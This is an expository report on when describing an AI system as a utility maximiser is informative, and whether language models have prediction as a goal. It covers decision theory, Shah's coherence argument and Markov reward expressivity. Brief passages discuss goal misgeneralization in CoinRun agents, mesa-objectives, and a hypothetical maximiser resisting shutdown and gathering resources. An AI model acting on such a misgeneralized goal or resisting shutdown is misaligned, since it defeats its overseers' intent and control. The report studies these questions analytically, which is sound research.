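# When a Utility Function Usefully Describes an AI System, and Whether Language Models Have Prediction as an Objective

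## Utility functions, policies and training losses

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe people who choose under uncertainty, and AI researchers use them to describe machines. For example, they might describe a chess program as maximising its chance of winning, and a delivery robot as maximising the number of parcels it delivers per hour.

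Describing a system with a utility function is useful if it helps someone predict what the system will do in situations nobody has observed. If any utility function is allowed, some utility function will fit whatever the system does, so the description is vacuous, meaning that it rules out no behaviour and predicts nothing. The usefulness of the description therefore depends heavily on the function class, which is the set of utility functions allowed.

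This report asks when it is informative to describe an AI system as maximising some utility function, and whether language models, the systems behind chat assistants, have the prediction of text as an objective. Developers do train these models to predict text, but that doesn't by itself settle the second question. "It maximises correct prediction" is itself a utility description, one of many possible for the same model, so it faces the same test as "it maximises parcels delivered". It should exclude some behaviour that the model could have shown, and observation should be able to count for or against it.

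### A choice between two lotteries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. She can end up dry with her hands free, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet. Decision theorists call an option a lottery if it yields outcomes with known probabilities, so both of her options are lotteries. Taking the umbrella yields "dry, carrying" for certain. Leaving it yields "wet" with probability 0.6 and "dry, free" with probability 0.4.

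Suppose her utilities are 10 for dry and free, 5 for dry and carrying, and 0 for wet. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If her utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, she ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it has 4, so she leaves it at home.

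Her choice therefore depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. Carrying an umbrella is halfway up the scale from worst to best with the first set of numbers, but only a third of the way up with the second. Since her chance of staying dry without the umbrella is 0.4, she carries it in the first case and leaves it behind in the second. The zero point and the unit don't matter, because adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes none of her choices.

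She carries the umbrella only to stay dry, so carrying it is an instrumental action, one that somebody takes for what it leads to and not for its own sake.

Suppose she walks every day. Her policy is the full rule by which she picks an action in every situation. "Take the umbrella when rain is more likely than not" is a policy, and so is "take it on Tuesdays". A policy covers situations that never arise, so watching her for a week leaves part of it unknown. A state is the condition of the world at one moment, such as her being at the office door, dry, with the umbrella in her hand. (Decision theorists often use "state" more narrowly, for facts outside the chooser's control, such as rain.) A history is the whole sequence of observations and actions, such as every forecast and decision since Monday. Two different histories can end in the same state.

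A reward is a number that a system receives as it acts. Reinforcement learning is a training method that makes the system more likely to repeat actions that scored well. A state-based reward depends only on the state reached, such as one point for each time the system arrives dry. A reward over histories can depend on anything in the history, such as whether the system carried the umbrella on alternate days regardless of the weather.

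The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward and utility are different things. A utility function ranks outcomes. Reward, according to the essay, strengthens some computations inside the network during training, and the trained agent need not value the reward itself.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The walker's utilities above were simply made up. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to recover such numbers from preferences, and which preferences allow it. They considered a chooser who has preferences over a set of lotteries, where the set also contains every mixture of the lotteries in it. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives, the preferences must meet four conditions:

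- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser ranks one at least as high as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this remains so after the chooser mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

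Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function over the outcomes such that the chooser always ranks lotteries by expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

Continuity makes the numbers measurable. If "wet" has utility 0 and "dry, free" has utility 1, the utility of carrying an umbrella is the chance of "dry, free" at which the walker finds a gamble between those two outcomes exactly as good as carrying. If that chance is one half, carrying has utility 0.5, which gives the first set of numbers on a different scale. A chance of one third would give the second set.

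The conditions exclude cyclic preferences. If a chooser strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no utility function over those three outcomes represents her preferences. But the theorem takes the list of outcomes as given, and its conditions don't limit how finely someone may divide outcomes or which outcome should get the highest utility.

Machines pose a further difficulty because an observer often has only their choices to go on. Some economists equate preference with choice, an approach called revealed preference theory. On this approach, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, preferences are automatically complete if the chooser must always choose something. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, so a chooser can lack a view about how some pairs of options compare.

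The theorem also does not establish that the chooser contains anything like a utility function. Several philosophers have objected that being representable by a utility function is different from having one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their reason is that a theorist can also represent the same chooser as someone who fails to maximise expected utility and whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. Preferring the expected-utility representation therefore requires an argument that the theorem does not provide.

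### Building a language model

A language model operates on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces represented as numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

A language model's first stage of training, pretraining, uses existing text, and *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* describes the usual source as massive amounts of text from the internet. The model predicts each token from only the ones before it, and the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. A passage of five tokens therefore provides four predictions, starting with the second token from the first, then the third from the first two. A loss function scores the predictions with one number, which is lower when the model gave more probability to the correct tokens. For language models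 this is normally the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of those tokens. The training procedure, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the loss and shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers it. After a very large number of these steps, the result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text.

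To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Each sampled token therefore becomes part of the input for all later ones, whereas in pretraining the passage is already complete and the model's predictions cannot change it.

The terms from the umbrella example mostly apply to language models. The tokens so far are a history, the next token is an action, and the model and sampling rule together are a policy, because they determine how likely each token is after any sequence. Reward has no counterpart in ordinary pretraining, where the model takes no actions and training only corrects its probabilities.

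Most people use models that have gone through post-training, which is any training that comes after text prediction. One common kind, instruction tuning, keeps the next-token loss but applies it to examples of requests with suitable answers, often counting only the answer's tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model generates an answer, a person or program scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a direct check, such as whether code passes its tests, or from a reward model, a second network that estimates how much people would like an answer. A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization* addresses the problem that each one is useful only up to some threshold. Several different losses and scores have therefore shaped the same set of parameters by the time a chat assistant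 is released.

### Three things called an objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguished what developers optimise a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. A third notion falls between these two and concerns only how the system's behaviour looks from outside.

The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the parameters to improve. Developers choose it and write it down. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes the typical method as stipulating a reward or supervision signal, then scoring the system by its expected reward or error.

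The behavioural objective is what an observer can describe the trained system as maximising. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, meaning an ideal method for inferring the reward that a system's behaviour maximises. This definition does not always identify a single objective, because many rewards can fit the same behaviour equally well. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) studies the whole set of these rewards. Its "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in each state it visited during training.

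The learned goal is a result that the trained model itself selects its outputs to bring about, and a model may not have one. Hubinger and colleagues use a strict version, the mesa-objective, which exists only if the model internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on a criterion represented inside it. Their example of something without such a goal is a bottle cap. An observer could describe the cap as maximising retained water because it keeps water in the bottle, but only its designer did any searching. Under this strict definition, whether a system has a goal depends on its internal structure, and its behaviour is at best evidence of that structure.

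The video game CoinRun shows how a training objective can differ from the goal that describes a trained agent's behaviour. In the original version, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right, with deadly obstacles in between. The only reward is a fixed one for collecting the coin, so the training objective depends only on coins. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on such levels, then moved the coin to random places they could reach. The agents generally ignored the coin and competently made their way to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" fitted their behaviour equally well in training, but only "get to the end" fitted it after the coin was moved.

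The measurement takes some care because an agent heading right will often run into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the small gap may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The 2021 experiments separated levels where the agent died or got stuck, a failure of capability, from levels where it missed the coin and reached the end. The layout of the training levels also matters. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the effect, then trained an agent with the same reward for the coin but placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and that agent went on to find coins anywhere.

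The behaviour of the first kind of agent does not show what result it selects its moves to bring about. A network that plans a route to the far wall would act this way, and so would one that has only reflexes (run right, jump at obstacles) and no representation of the wall. Researchers use "goal-directedness" for the degree to which a tendency to bring about some result explains a system's behaviour, and the two networks could score the same on these levels. Identifying a network's goal from its internals is also difficult. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 linear networks on one of two tasks, then tested whether a classifier could tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This shows that a task known to the experimenters can be unrecoverable by this method, but results from linear networks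 are weak support for the paper's general claim that weights do not directly encode goals.

Behaviour can also change to match the training objective. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on rewards alone. Transformers rewarded for the final outcome behaved most like a policy that plans over all the remaining steps, while those rewarded for each step behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead.

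The sentence "a language model's objective is to predict the next token" can mean three things. If it refers to the training objective of a base model, it is true because developers trained the model that way. If it describes behaviour, it means that the model's outputs match what a good predictor would give, including on text unlike anything in the training data. If it refers to a learned goal, it is the much stronger claim that the model selects its outputs for their effect on how accurate its predictions turn out to be. A model with that goal might be expected, given the chance, to choose words that make the following text easier to predict.

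## A robot that twitches at random

A robot could have a random number generator connected directly to its motors, so that each number moves it left or right. It would have no plan and no preferences in the ordinary sense. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that even this robot perfectly maximises expected utility, provided the utility function may depend on the whole history.

Shah was answering an argument that very capable AI systems will look like maximisers of expected utility, which many people think are dangerous. The argument says that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is using a strategy that some other strategy is certain to beat. People shouldn't expect to catch such a mistake in a system much smarter than themselves, since the system could catch it too. Shah objected that every system, including harmless ones, looks like a maximiser of expected utility.

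### The construction

Shah's utility function U scores each action a that the robot could take after each history h:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy that supplied the scores earns 1 at every step, and a policy that acts differently earns less.

Suppose the robot runs for three steps and the generator produces left, right, left, whatever the robot has done before. Of the eight possible sequences, left-right-left scores 3, the three that differ from it in one place score 2, the three that differ in two places score 1, and right-left-right scores 0. The robot has therefore maximized U. If the generator had produced right-right-left, constructing U the same way would have given a different function, with right-right-left scoring highest. Nobody can write down U without first knowing the generator's output, so U can't help predict that output.

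The formula assumes that the policy picks one action after each history, so it needs a small adjustment for a robot that really tosses a coin at each step. An observer can count the result of the toss as part of the history, so that the history determines the twitch. Alternatively, the observer can give every action the same utility, so that every policy is a maximiser. No function that adds up scores in this way makes tossing the coin strictly better than both fixed choices, because the average of two scores never exceeds the higher one.

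This robot is not trying to twitch. A machine that maximised its total number of twitches might well be dangerous, because it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off and to gather resources for repairs. The random robot does neither. If it breaks down at noon, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns 1 to breaking down at noon.

The same trick undermines the common worry that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. If a function assigns a 1 or a 0 to each history, it could be slightly wrong by assigning a 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, which isn't catastrophic. Shah concluded that the worry applies to a much narrower set of functions, those that are wrong about something general, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality.

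### The earlier version and a correction

Shah cited an earlier paper that had used the same construction for a more hopeful purpose. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed using reward models to train agents to do what their users intend, and argued that a suitable reward function exists in principle. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids a list of known problems, such as resisting being switched off. According to the paper, if H isn't empty, there is a reward function whose optimal policies all stay within H. The paper's trivial example rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H.

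David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, pointed out that Shah's version omits the condition that the agent must get 0 at every later step once it departs from the policy. In Shah's version, the agent loses one point for a wrong action and can go on collecting points afterwards.

The correction matters if, for example, the three-step robot's first twitch to the left tips it off a table and ends the run, so that it scores 1 in total. A robot that twitched right instead would score 0 at the first step, stay on the table, and score 1 for each of the next two twitches, for a total of 2. Shah's function therefore ranks the robot that deviated above the one the function was supposed to describe. With the correction, the deviating robot scores 0 throughout, so the original robot's score of 1 is the highest possible. Shah replied that he had been assuming runs that never end. Either version works in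 that case, because a robot that follows the policy can score 1 at every step.

The two uses of the construction put different histories in the set. Leike and colleagues fill it with behaviour that people want, which at least gives training a target. Shah fills it with whatever the robot does, so no behaviour could count against the description. Leike and colleagues also list what could go wrong in practice: the reward model might be too small to represent the function, might need too much data to learn it, or might generalise badly, and the trained agent might not come close enough to H.

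### What the theorem still does

All of this is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which Shah reads as a result about how briefly someone can describe an agent's choices. Listing the agent's choice from every pair of N outcomes takes N(N − 1)/2 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking gives the same information in N entries. For 100 outcomes, that is 100 entries instead of 4,950.

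When the choices are between lotteries, a utility function is a much shorter description than a list of choices. Even a few outcomes can be combined into infinitely many lotteries, so no one could list every choice between them. If the preferences meet the theorem's conditions, one number for each outcome is enough to work out the choice between any two lotteries.

This saving depends on the same outcomes coming up in many choices. The walker with the umbrella can get wet on Monday or on Tuesday, so a utility for "wet" that an observer infers from Monday's choice helps predict Tuesday's. But if every history is a separate outcome, "wet on Tuesday after carrying an umbrella on a dry Monday" comes up only once, so the utility the observer assigns to it doesn't help predict any later choice.

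The table of numbers also becomes very long. A robot with two possible twitches has 8 possible histories after three steps and 1,048,576 after twenty. A plain table of its policy for twenty steps would list one action for each history in which the robot might have to move, or 1,048,575 entries. U scores both possible actions after each of those histories, so its table has twice as many entries as the policy it was copied from.

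The theorem's conditions also rule out less. Most of them concern lotteries, and an observer who sees only which history occurred has no probabilities to apply them to. The observer can always satisfy the remaining condition, transitivity, by ranking the history that occurred above the others.

### Fine individuation

Philosophers had already found this problem in human choices. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, discusses moderate Humeans, who agree with David Hume that no preference is irrational on its own but hold that some combinations of preferences are, such as cyclic ones. Broome argues that they can't maintain the second claim.

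His example, set out in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018), is a man called Maurice. Maurice chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. His preferences seem to go in a circle. Maurice answers that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down mountaineering, but not if he had turned down Rome, so he counts these as two different outcomes. His preferences then form a ranking without a circle, from best to worst: home after declining Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home after declining mountaineering.

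Dividing outcomes this way is called fine individuation. Maurice's distinction is sensible, but if every distinction is allowed, no pattern of choice is cyclic, so transitivity rules out nothing. Broome called this the emptiness problem.

Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) made the point about observed behaviour. Suppose someone picks X over Y, then Y over Z, then Z over X. The Y she turned down and the Y she later picked were available at different times and alongside different alternatives, so an observer can't establish that they were the same option. Shah's construction is the extreme case, because any difference in the past makes two outcomes different. Shah later said that Dreier's text contained basically all the technical content of his own argument.

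Philosophers disagree about how to prevent outcomes from being distinguished so finely that any behaviour counts as consistent. Broome suggested two rules. One treats outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. The other allows any distinction but requires indifference wherever there is no good reason for a preference. Both rules imply that a single preference can be irrational on its own, which a Humean can't accept.

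Dreier proposed a milder test, which involves asking Maurice about his reasons. If Maurice cares how mountaineering compares with staying at home in particular, his choices are rational. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or had noticed and didn't care, they are irrational. The test relies on preferences that nobody could act on, such as one between mountaineering and staying at home after declining Rome. Mamou objects that the test can miss good reasons. One of his characters makes the same choices as Maurice, but only because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. Asking her about mountaineering wouldn't reveal this. Mamou concludes that decision theory begins once somebody has described the options, and that choosing the description needs a separate theory.

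The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more relaxed response: accept that everyone's preferences fit expected utility theory, and use the theory only to organise a description of what people believe and want. Nobody can then violate the theory. That may be acceptable for describing people, but it gives up on describing a machine in a way that could turn out wrong. Dreier's test doesn't help much either, since the robot has no reasons to report. Before looking at what the robot does, an observer has to decide which differences between outcomes count.

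### Replies to Shah

In a review of Shah's argument, Vanessa Kosoy agreed that the theorem doesn't show that an agent has goals. But she doubted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing Shah was criticising, had claimed that it did. She read him as claiming that if an agent is already goal-directed, it must maximise expected utility, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying it.

Shah accepted the conditional claim but replied that readers were taking away the stronger one, whatever Yudkowsky had meant. He added that an argument for danger needs a separate reason to expect goals. One possible reason is that training removes odd preferences over histories. Kosoy granted that "goal-directed agents maximise expected utility" is also vacuous unless something limits the utility function, so the two mostly agreed about the theorem. She thought researchers should look for better assumptions.

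Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, also accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed the useful question, which is whether modelling a system as a maximiser is worth the effort. He compared two computer programs that predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picks the one that scores best on a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot actually brings about. The second program is longer and predicts no better. If the twitches follow a complicated pattern, the first program has to be longer, but Fernandez expects it to still be shorter than the second. By contrast, someone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but would usually do better to ask which move would help it win.

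Fernandez therefore proposed that a system seems goal-directed to someone if they can best predict it by treating it as a maximiser. Shah replied that an argument for danger based on this definition would also apply to laptops. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, but they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world.

The laptop example is a good objection to a definition that depends on what the observer knows. It has less force against Fernandez's other definition, which counts a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as a maximiser. That definition depends only slightly on the choice of programming language, but it is hard to apply because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. Another commenter objected that, in practice, anyone who had worked out a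 proposed AI system's behaviour well enough to tell whether a maximiser is the best model of it could check directly whether the system does anything dangerous.

Krueger also appealed to simplicity. A policy with no pattern across histories would need an enormous lookup table. After 300 steps with two options each, there are about 2 × 10^90 histories, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build a table that large, so the systems people can build are not typical of all possible policies. Shah agreed with the broad point but noted that the twitching robot is easy to build, so simplicity excludes most policies but not all the ones that lack goals.

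John Wentworth thought it misleading to say that all behaviour maximises expected utility, because this is true only if outcomes are defined trivially. He added that the argument from histories works less well once someone specifies what a system would do in counterfactual situations, which is often possible in practice. His example was the bacterium *E. coli* swimming in search of food. Its resources are limited, so the theorems yield substantive predictions about how it will use them. It would also be informative if those predictions turned out to be false.

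Shah conceded that the description is informative in such cases, and that the necessary assumptions about a particular system's resources are often easy and obvious. He was criticising the abstract argument. Because that argument assumes only that an AI system is intelligent, it cannot draw on the system's counterfactual behaviour.

Counterfactual behaviour may not be enough by itself, though, because U fits the robot's actions equally well after real histories and after ones that never occur. Extra situations can count against a utility description only if the same outcomes recur in them, so that the utility inferred for an outcome in one situation must also hold in the next. Food gained and energy spent recur across the bacterium's situations, but a complete history never recurs.

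## Choices over money and over states of the world

Money is an outcome that can recur, since someone can win a thousand dollars on Monday and again on Tuesday. So if utility may depend only on money, describing someone as maximizing a utility function should rule out some patterns of choice.

*When do utility functions constrain?*, by an author using the name Hoagy, addresses the worry that utility functions can explain any behaviour. It considers particular classes of utility functions rather than utility functions in general. Hoagy wrote the post in one day as a participant in a summer programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and Pace (2019) collected it in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*.

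### The Allais choices

Hoagy's first example is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. The first choice is between lotteries A and B, and the second is between C and D. In the usual version, the probabilities are:

| Lottery | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

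Many people choose A over B because they don't want to risk losing a certain million. They also choose D over C, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and the prize is five times as large.

No utility function of money alone fits both choices. Let $0 have utility 0, $1 million have utility 1, and $5 million have utility v. A has an expected utility of 1 and B has 0.89 + 0.10v, so A is better only if v is below 1.1. C has 0.11 and D has 0.10v, so D is better only if v is above 1.1, which contradicts the first condition.

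The choices violate the independence condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. A and B both contain a 0.89 chance of $1 million. Replacing that with a 0.89 chance of nothing turns A into C and B into D. Since the same part is replaced in both lotteries, independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D. Hoagy wrote that most people's choices here are incompatible with any preference ordering, which is slightly too strong. Someone could rank the lotteries A, B, D, C without any cycle, although that ranking can't come from the expected utility of money.

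Suppose the person makes the first choice on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and her utility depends on the day as well as the money. If v is 1.05 on Monday, A has an expected utility of 1 and B has 0.995, so she chooses A. If v is 2 on Tuesday, C has 0.11 and D has 0.20, so she chooses D, and the two choices no longer conflict.

The change also removes every other conflict of this kind. For any two different lotteries, some utility function favours the first and another favours the second. If each choice between two lotteries comes at its own time, an observer can use a new function each time and fit any sequence of choices. The person can still make a mistake by her own standards, as Hoagy noted, but an observer could not tell from her behaviour that she had. One variable that can vary freely in this way is enough to make the description vacuous.

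Even without time, utility functions of money allow a great deal. The Allais choices conflict only because the same amounts appear in both pairs. Suppose the prizes in the second pair are $1,000,001 and $5,000,001. An observer could assign these utilities:

- nothing: 0
- $1,000,000: 1
- $1,000,001: 1.001
- $5,000,000: 1.05
- $5,000,001: 2

More money is always better on this list, and the person still chooses A from the first pair and the new version of D from the second. But the last dollar adds almost as much utility as the first million. Most people would call this absurd, but the theorem's conditions don't exclude it.

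### Linear, smooth and strange functions

Hoagy considered several ways of excluding such functions. The simplest is to fix a short list of outcomes, such as being alive in twenty years or not, and treat every decision as a lottery over them. Hoagy's only objection was that this can't express very much.

A second option is to allow only linear functions, under which each extra unit of something adds the same utility. Hoagy's example, taken from a talk by Yudkowsky, is a hospital that tries to save as many lives as possible. Expected utility describes the hospital well, but Hoagy found this unsurprising because the example assumes that the hospital's preferences are a linear function of a lasting quantity in the world.

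Assuming that a person's utility rises linearly with money leads to strong predictions about their choices. B pays $1.39 million on average and A pays $1 million, while D pays $500,000 on average and C pays $110,000, so the person would choose B and D. Many people choose A, so the assumption is false for them.

Looser classes include functions that peak at a target and fall off with distance from it, which would suit a thermostat, and cubic or other polynomial functions. Allowing any polynomial sets no limit in practice, because a polynomial can exactly fit any finite list of amounts and utilities, including the absurd list above.

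Hoagy's instinct was to require smooth preferences over a few resources that persist and keep roughly the same value over time. In the Allais case, if the value of money changes little between Monday and Tuesday, the observer can't switch v from 1.05 to 2 overnight. If utility is smooth, one dollar can't add 0.95 to utility.

A person with a smooth utility function can still show the pattern when the amounts differ by a dollar. Suppose utility never falls as money increases. Adding the two comparisons together shows that the difference in expected utility between A and B, plus the difference between D and C, can't exceed a tenth of the utility that the 5,000,001st dollar adds. If that dollar adds almost nothing, the person must be almost indifferent in both choices. An observer could test for this near-indifference by asking whether she would give up a few thousand dollars to keep her preferred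 lottery each time.

But smoothness isn't necessary either. Hoagy imagined someone who only wants a number to have a large denominator when written in lowest terms. This person ranks 5/9 above 3/4 and is indifferent between 5/9 and 1/9. As a function of money, this utility would jump wildly, and an observer could learn very little from it about ordinary financial decisions.

The assumption that a person cares only about the denominator of her bank balance becomes informative if her actions multiply the balance by fractions. Suppose she has 3/4 of a dollar and can multiply it by 1/5, which gives 3/20, or by 5/3, which gives 5/4. If she picks 3/20, giving up more than a dollar, an observer who makes this assumption can infer that she prefers a denominator of 20 to one of 4. She should then also prefer multiplying by 7/5, which gives 21/20, to multiplying by 1/3, which gives 1/4, even though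 21/20 is now the larger amount. If she doesn't, no utility function that depends only on the denominator fits her choices.

The example is contrived, as Hoagy admitted, but it shows that whether a class of utility functions is informative depends on both the shape of the functions and what the available actions can change.

### A necessary condition

Hoagy therefore proposed that the label "utility maximiser" restricts a system's behaviour only if, for every utility function in the class, the system's available actions systematically change the expected utility available to it.

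Suppose an observer allows any utility function that depends only on a person's bank balance and rises with it. The observer can use this class of functions to predict a lot about her investments, but not which hat she will wear. All the hats leave her balance the same, so every function in the class assigns them equal utility.

The condition has to hold for every function in the class because, if even one gives all the available actions the same expected utility, every action maximises that function and the observer can use it to explain any choice. The constant function, which assigns the same utility to every outcome, does this in every situation. Hoagy noted that almost any natural class contains the constant function, so the observer must deliberately exclude it. One commenter thought this note unnecessary because the constant function already fails the condition.

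Meeting the condition isn't sufficient. Suppose a class has just two functions, one that assigns more utility to turning left and one that assigns more to turning right. Neither is indifferent, but a single turn in either direction fits one of them. Shah's functions for the twitching robot are a larger example, since every possible policy fits at least one of them.

The condition doesn't require the observer to use the same function for more than one choice. If the system turns twice and the observer must keep one of the two functions for both turns, left-left and right-right are possible but mixed sequences are not. If the observer can pick a new function for each turn, all four sequences are possible, as they were when utility could vary freely with the day.

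Hoagy thought this explains why economics textbooks make maximisation look like a substantial assumption. A textbook's utility function may be logarithmic or quadratic, but its author has chosen the function and the decision to fit each other, so the available actions always change the amount of utility. Readers then conclude that the results follow from maximisation alone.

### One robot, two starting rooms

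The same reasoning applies to states of the world. Suppose a cleaning robot starts some mornings in the kitchen (X) and others in the hall (X'). From either room it can move to the bedroom (Y) or the study (Z), and neither move uses any resources. It always goes from X to Y and from X' to Z.

No state-based reward makes both choices strictly best. Let W(Y) be the reward for being in the bedroom plus the most reward the robot can collect afterwards, and define W(Z) in the same way for the study. The reward available afterwards depends only on which room the robot is in. Y is therefore strictly best from X only if W(Y) is greater than W(Z), but Z is strictly best from X' only if W(Z) is greater than W(Y).

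A reward that depends on the state and the action easily fits the robot's behavior. It gives 1 for going to Y from X, 1 for going to Z from X', and 0 for everything else. The same construction fitted the twitching robot, but used histories instead of states.

The state-based class becomes more restrictive as the number of starting rooms grows. With ten rooms that each offer the same two moves, the robot could follow any of 1,024 policies. A state-based reward can make only two of them strictly best, always going to Y or always going to Z, so an observer who sees the robot's choice in one room can predict its choices in the other nine.

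A defender of the state-based description could still save it in several ways. The defender could say that the two rooms are equally good, but then every policy is optimal, so the observer has to rule out ties, as with the constant function. A reward of 10 for Y, a reward of 8 for Z and a penalty of 3 for moving from X' to Y would also fit the robot's behaviour, but they explain it only if somebody can measure the penalty independently, for example from the battery. The observer could also divide the states more finely, so that "in the study, having come from the hall" is different from "in the study, having come from the kitchen". But if each state records the whole past, states are the same as histories, and the class again rules out nothing.

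### What Markov rewards cannot express

Reinforcement learning normally uses a class between these two. A Markov reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies which tasks such rewards can express. It considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The rankings may leave some pairs unranked.

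They proved that for each kind there are tasks that no Markov reward captures. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are always left, always up, always right and always down. No Markov reward makes these four strictly better than all the others.

A smaller example has two states and two actions. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so the agent may take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the other way round. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both states must also be optimal. A Markov reward scores each choice in the state where it occurs, so it cannot make the right action in one state depend on what the agent does in the other.

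These results concern sets and rankings of policies. For a single policy that picks one action in each state, a reward like the cleaning robot's always works. Abel and colleagues list one policy that no reward can single out, but only because it differs from another policy in a state the agent never reaches. So some Markov reward fits everything an observer could see of a machine with a fixed response to each state. A Markov reward fits a robot that alternates between Y and Z from the same room only if the two are equally good or the state records which comes next.

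The proofs assume a finite environment, policies without randomness, and a fixed discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. They also leave out how an agent learns and measure a policy by its expected total reward from the starting state. There are tasks that no reward expresses even when the designer can also choose the discount factor or how actions lead to new states.

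Tasks that no reward can express are also common. Abel and colleagues studied small environments, usually with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a suitable reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had none. The share with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike, though the researchers caution that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

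They also show that a task can be expressible as a reward in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. This matters for prediction because an observer who finds a reward that fits a system's behaviour in one environment can't assume that it will fit the same task in another, even if the states and actions have the same names.

Abel and colleagues also gave efficient algorithms that decide whether any Markov reward expresses a given task in a given finite environment, and that construct one if it exists. They left a general description of the inexpressible tasks to future work. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express tasks in three narrower classes: tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and tasks that concern what the agent could have done as well as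 what it did.

### States that an experiment could tell apart

The robot example depends on a decision to count the study as the same state whichever room the robot came from. Vanessa Kosoy's 2019 essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* offers a principled way to make this decision. Two situations count as the same state if no sequence of later actions could reveal a difference between them, even statistically. Kosoy calls states defined this way instrumental states.

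If the robot's wheels are muddy after going through the hall and clean after going through the kitchen, the two arrivals in the study are different instrumental states, because someone could check the wheels or the carpet. If the route leaves no trace that an agent could still observe, the two arrivals are the same state and must get the same reward.

An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each instrumental state. It must be continuous, and it must assign an even mixture of two states the average of their rewards, because no experiment can distinguish such a mixture from a coin toss between them. Kosoy proved that every such function corresponds to an experiment in which the agent follows a procedure that is certain to end. The result is an estimate, correct on average, of the reward in the state where the procedure began.

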